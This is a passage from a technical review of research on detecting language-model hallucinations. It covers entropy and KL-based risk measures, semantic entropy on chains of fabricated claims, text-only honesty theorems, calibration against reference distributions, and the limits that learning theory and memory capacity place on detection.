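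Chakrabarti calls the two terms squared bias and risk. Suppose $M$ gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. If $O$ gives them the same probabilities, both terms are zero. If $O$ gives them 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, the KL is 2.46 nats and the variance is 1.90. $M$'s entropy is 0.39 nats in both cases.

The paper's further claim that no component of the risk term is available to the model itself is too strong, because the variance of $\delta$ includes the variance of $\ln p_M$, which depends only on $M$. Computing the whole term still requires $O$.

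Chakrabarti tested what this means for semantic entropy on long factual answers from four Qwen3 models. Web searches checked the individual claims in each answer. The test then compared the first false claim in a run of false claims with those that came directly after it (mean semantic entropy in nats):

| Model size | First false claim | Following false claims | Drop | Number of first claims | Number of following claims |
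|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.365 | 0.264 | 28% | 763 | 4,588 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.296 | 0.204 | 31% | 737 | 2,754 |
| 4 billion | 0.306 | 0.203 | 33% | 708 | 2,110 |
| 8 billion | 0.255 | 0.167 | 34% | 650 | 1,448 |

For every model, semantic entropy was lower on false claims that followed an initial fabrication than on the initial fabrication itself, and these later claims made up almost four fifths of the false claims in the test. The proposed explanation is that a model is uncertain when it first makes something up, but continues fluently once the false premise is in the text. Token entropy halved within one token of the start of a fabrication, while the KL divergence from the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve.

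This is evidence of a weaker signal, but not of the blindness in the paper's headline. The comparison also includes only false claims. If true claims late in an answer also have lower semantic entropy, a detector with a lower threshold might separate true from false claims there as well as it does at the start. Measuring AUROC at each position would settle this.

A related experiment used the stronger model to steer the weaker one. At risky points, the method reduced the probability of tokens whose $\delta$ was far from its average, while keeping the KL between the two models fixed. Across six models, this removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. Chakrabarti attributes the improvement to lower risk. But the adjustment uses the stronger model's probability for each token, so it can also pass on some of that model's knowledge, even with the KL held fixed. Either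 way, the method requires running a second, better model alongside the first.

### What the text alone can reveal

Many users can't see the model's probabilities. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) study a supervisor who sees only the text of an answer. They call a model epistemically honest if it gives the correct answer with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ when a question has one, and abstains with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ when it doesn't.

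The first theorem concerns a model whose output depends only on the question. Suppose someone asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The study exists in one possible world but not in another. The model receives the same question in both worlds, so it assigns the same probabilities. To be honest in both, it would have to answer with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ and abstain with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is below 0.5, these probabilities add up to more than 1, so no such model can be honest in both worlds.

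The proof is correct, but its standard requires knowing without any evidence whether a study exists, which no person could do either. A real model has to be honest in only one world, the one its training data come from. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a model that has learned which studies exist.

The other theorem concerns whether training could teach a model to use retrieved documents honestly. It assumes that the supervisor has a limited budget for checking each answer, and that checking a certain plausible fabrication would exceed this budget in both worlds. The supervisor therefore sees the same thing in both worlds and gives the same reward. Mason and Anand conclude that no learning algorithm can reach honest behaviour on that question.

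That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Because the rewards are equal, training on this question doesn't teach the model to treat the two worlds differently. But the model also trains on questions that the supervisor can check. If it learns from those to abstain when the documents don't mention a study, it may do the same here. The documents differ between the two worlds, so its behaviour can differ too. The theorem still shows that a model can't learn honesty solely from rewards for answers the supervisor can't check.

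Mason and Anand also prove that adding more judges doesn't help if each one sees only what the previous one passed on, a result that resembles the data processing inequality. The theorem doesn't cover a second judge who can look at the original sources, or a service that provides token probabilities along with the text. They verified parts of the argument with proof-checking software, and they note that this establishes only what follows from their definitions. It doesn't show that the definitions describe real systems.

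The experiment tested four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100 answerable questions and 100 designed to invite fabrication. The models stated higher confidence for fabrications, with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36. A rule that treated high stated confidence as a warning would therefore score between 0.64 and 0.72. The text of these answers thus contained some evidence of fabrication, so the theorem's condition of identical observations didn't hold exactly.

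Token entropy did somewhat better, at 0.757. Without any checking, 75.8% of responses were acceptable. Checking the longest 30% of responses raised this to 87.6%, and checking the 30% with the highest entropy raised it to 90.2%. Checking a random 30% would raise it to about 83% if every check fixed the error it found.

The text-only theorems don't apply when token probabilities are available, but the resulting score still depends only on the model's own distribution. On questions that asked for citations, the models invented references fluently, with lower entropy than when they recalled real ones. Looking up the citations corrected some of these mistakes and raised the 30% figure to 91.8%. Honest refusals cause a different problem, because a model trained to say "I don't know" may do so with the same low entropy as a correct answer.

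### Calibration can't restore lost information

An outside reference can correct a model's probabilities if it is available for enough past cases. Dixon (2026), in *Identification and Learning of Semantic Observation Kernels*, tested this on 520 artificial financial scenarios. A known statistical model generated the evidence in each, so the correct probabilities of three market conditions (favourable, weakening and severe stress) were known exactly. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini read the evidence and assigned probabilities to a fixed set of answer codes. Dixon used 240 scenarios to fit a map from the models' probabilities to the correct ones.

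The raw probabilities could be badly wrong. In one case the correct probability of the first condition was 99.3%, but the language model gave it 34.9% and preferred the second. On 100 scenarios that played no part in the fitting, calibration reduced the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the correct distribution:

| Model | Before calibration | After calibration | 90% regions that contained the correct distribution |
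|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.190 | 0.039 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.151 | 0.037 | 90 of 100 |

This large improvement doesn't contradict the argument about confident errors. The fitted map contains information from the reference cases, so the corrected score no longer depends on the model alone. But once the map is fixed, two cases with the same model probabilities still get the same corrected probabilities.

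Dixon gives a medical example with two patients, whose correct log-odds of needing urgent care are 0.8 and −0.8 (probabilities of 69% and 31%). If the model's wording depends only on the square of the log-odds, it is the same for both patients. Any rule that estimates the log-odds from the wording alone must then be off by at least 0.8 on average for one of them, however many calibration cases it uses. A more elaborate correction can't recover the sign of the log-odds from that wording, though a different prompt might reveal it.

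Information that is nearly lost causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the model's probability of urgent wording is a logistic function of $a$ times the correct log-odds. If $a$ is 1, a rise in the wording probability from 50% to 51% means the correct probability has also risen from 50% to 51%. If $a$ is 0.05, the same rise means the correct probability has risen from 50% to 69%. The function has an exact inverse in both cases, but with the smaller $a$, a small error in measuring the wording probability produces a large error in the inferred correct probability.

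The calibration also depends on how the evidence is presented. A companion paper, *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026), reports that the results were largely stable when the evidence was paraphrased, but that its order still affected them. Both papers rely on artificial cases with known probabilities. For most questions people ask a language model, nobody can supply a correct distribution to calibrate against, and a map fitted to market scenarios is not guaranteed to work for other kinds of questions.

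### Detecting errors from true examples

A detector could instead learn what is true from a large collection of correct statements, then check outputs against what it has learned. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies when this can succeed. It assumes a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it. One of these sets, $K$, is the real one, but the detector isn't told which. It is given the statements in $K$ one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and at each step it can check whether the language model would output particular statements. Let $G$ be the set of everything the model can output. The detector has to determine whether $G$ lies entirely within $K$, and it succeeds if its answer is eventually correct and stays correct.

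Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when a learner could identify $K$ from the same examples. Learning theorists have studied that problem, called language identification, since the 1960s, and it is impossible for most collections of languages.

To prove one half of the equivalence, note that a learner that has identified $K$ can detect errors by going through the statements outside $K$ and checking whether the model outputs any of them. Conversely, a working detector can be used to identify $K$. If we give it each possible world in turn as if it were the model's output, it will eventually determine which worlds contain only true statements. The first world on the list that passes this test and contains every example so far must eventually be $K$.

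A small example shows how detection fails. Let the statements be the whole numbers from 1 upwards. The true set is either all of them or the numbers from 1 to $n$ for some $n$, and the model can output any number. An adversary shows the detector 1 repeatedly. If the true set were just 1, the model would be hallucinating, so the detector must eventually flag it. The adversary then adds 2 and repeats 1 and 2 until the detector flags the model again, then adds 3, and so on. If this goes on forever, the true set is all the numbers and the model never hallucinated, but the detector has flagged it infinitely many times.

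The paper's example appears to be wrong. It takes the possible worlds to be the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and states that no detector exists for them. But the smallest multiple of any number is the number itself, so the smallest number a detector has seen so far will eventually identify the true set. This doesn't affect the theorem.

### Why labelled errors help

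Detection becomes possible for every countable collection of worlds if the detector also sees false statements, labeled as false. In Karbasi and colleagues' version, the adversary lists every possible statement and marks each one as true or false. The detector only needs to check whether the model can output any of the statements marked false so far. If the model can output a falsehood, that falsehood eventually appears on the list, and the verdict is correct from then on. In the example with whole numbers, the detector no longer has to guess whether 2 is false or just hasn't been listed yet.

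This agrees with some of the filter experiments, in which probes and selectors trained on labelled answers did better than unlabelled scores. But the positive theorem needs a label for every falsehood in the worst case, and it doesn't establish how many labels a useful detector needs. The paper also cites the theorem as support for training on human feedback, though that support is indirect because people who choose the better of two responses don't necessarily mark which statements are false.

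Karbasi and colleagues' model leaves out prompts, errors in the training data, statements that are neither true nor false, and limits on computing power. They argue that this strengthens the negative result, since detection should be harder in practice than in their model. But their model is also stricter than practice in some ways. The detector must succeed in every world on the list, with examples in any order, and must eventually stop making mistakes, whereas a deployed filter can be useful if it catches 80% of errors on one kind of question.

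The verdict also applies to the model as a whole, so a model that outputs one falsehood among a billion truths counts as hallucinating. Someone using a filter wants to know whether a particular answer is false. And because the verdict only has to be correct eventually, an observer can't tell whether the detector has already settled on its final verdict. For these reasons, neither theorem predicts the error rate of a real detector.

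### Errors from limited memory

A model that has seen every fact may still lack room to store them all. Rate–distortion theory, the part of information theory that relates storage to permitted errors, shows what this costs. Suppose $n$ facts are scattered at random among a vastly larger number of equally plausible falsehoods. A model with $B$ bits of memory gives each statement a score. Then, approximately,

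$$\frac{B}{n} \ge \mathrm{KL}(\text{scores on facts} \parallel \text{scores on falsehoods})$$

with KL in bits. The scores come from the memory, so by the data processing inequality they can't hold more than $B$ bits about which statements are true. When facts are rare, the information that one statement's score gives about its truth is about the share of facts times this KL. Adding it up over all statements gives $n$ times the KL. The least memory that can meet a given standard of accuracy is thus the smallest KL between any two score distributions that meet it, and efficient codes need little more than that when $n$ is large.

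If the model can only accept or reject a statement, 2 bits per fact allow the following:

| Facts accepted | Lowest possible share of falsehoods accepted |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 90% | 15.2% |
| 50% | 1.6% |

A model that accepts every fact must also accept a quarter of the falsehoods, and it gives them the same score as the facts, so its scores can't separate the accepted falsehoods from the facts. This is the problem of confident errors again, here caused by limited memory. More memory helps, but if there are a million falsehoods for each fact, a model with 10 bits per fact still accepts almost 1,000 falsehoods for every accepted fact. Storing the list of facts exactly would take about 21 bits per fact.

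The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because a model can also reject facts. The last row of the table describes a model that has forgotten half of what it learned but rarely accepts anything false. Training and grading that reward guessing would favour the first row, and a high penalty for errors would favour the last.

The assumption that facts are random matters most when applying the bound to deployed systems. Many facts follow patterns, so a model can store them in fewer bits than the bound suggests. For example, a model that has stored a person's home town can infer the country. The assumption is more accurate for arbitrary details such as birthdays or telephone numbers. The bound also doesn't show how much of a real model's memory goes to facts, or whether training uses that memory efficiently. A system that can search a database has the database's memory as well as its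 own.
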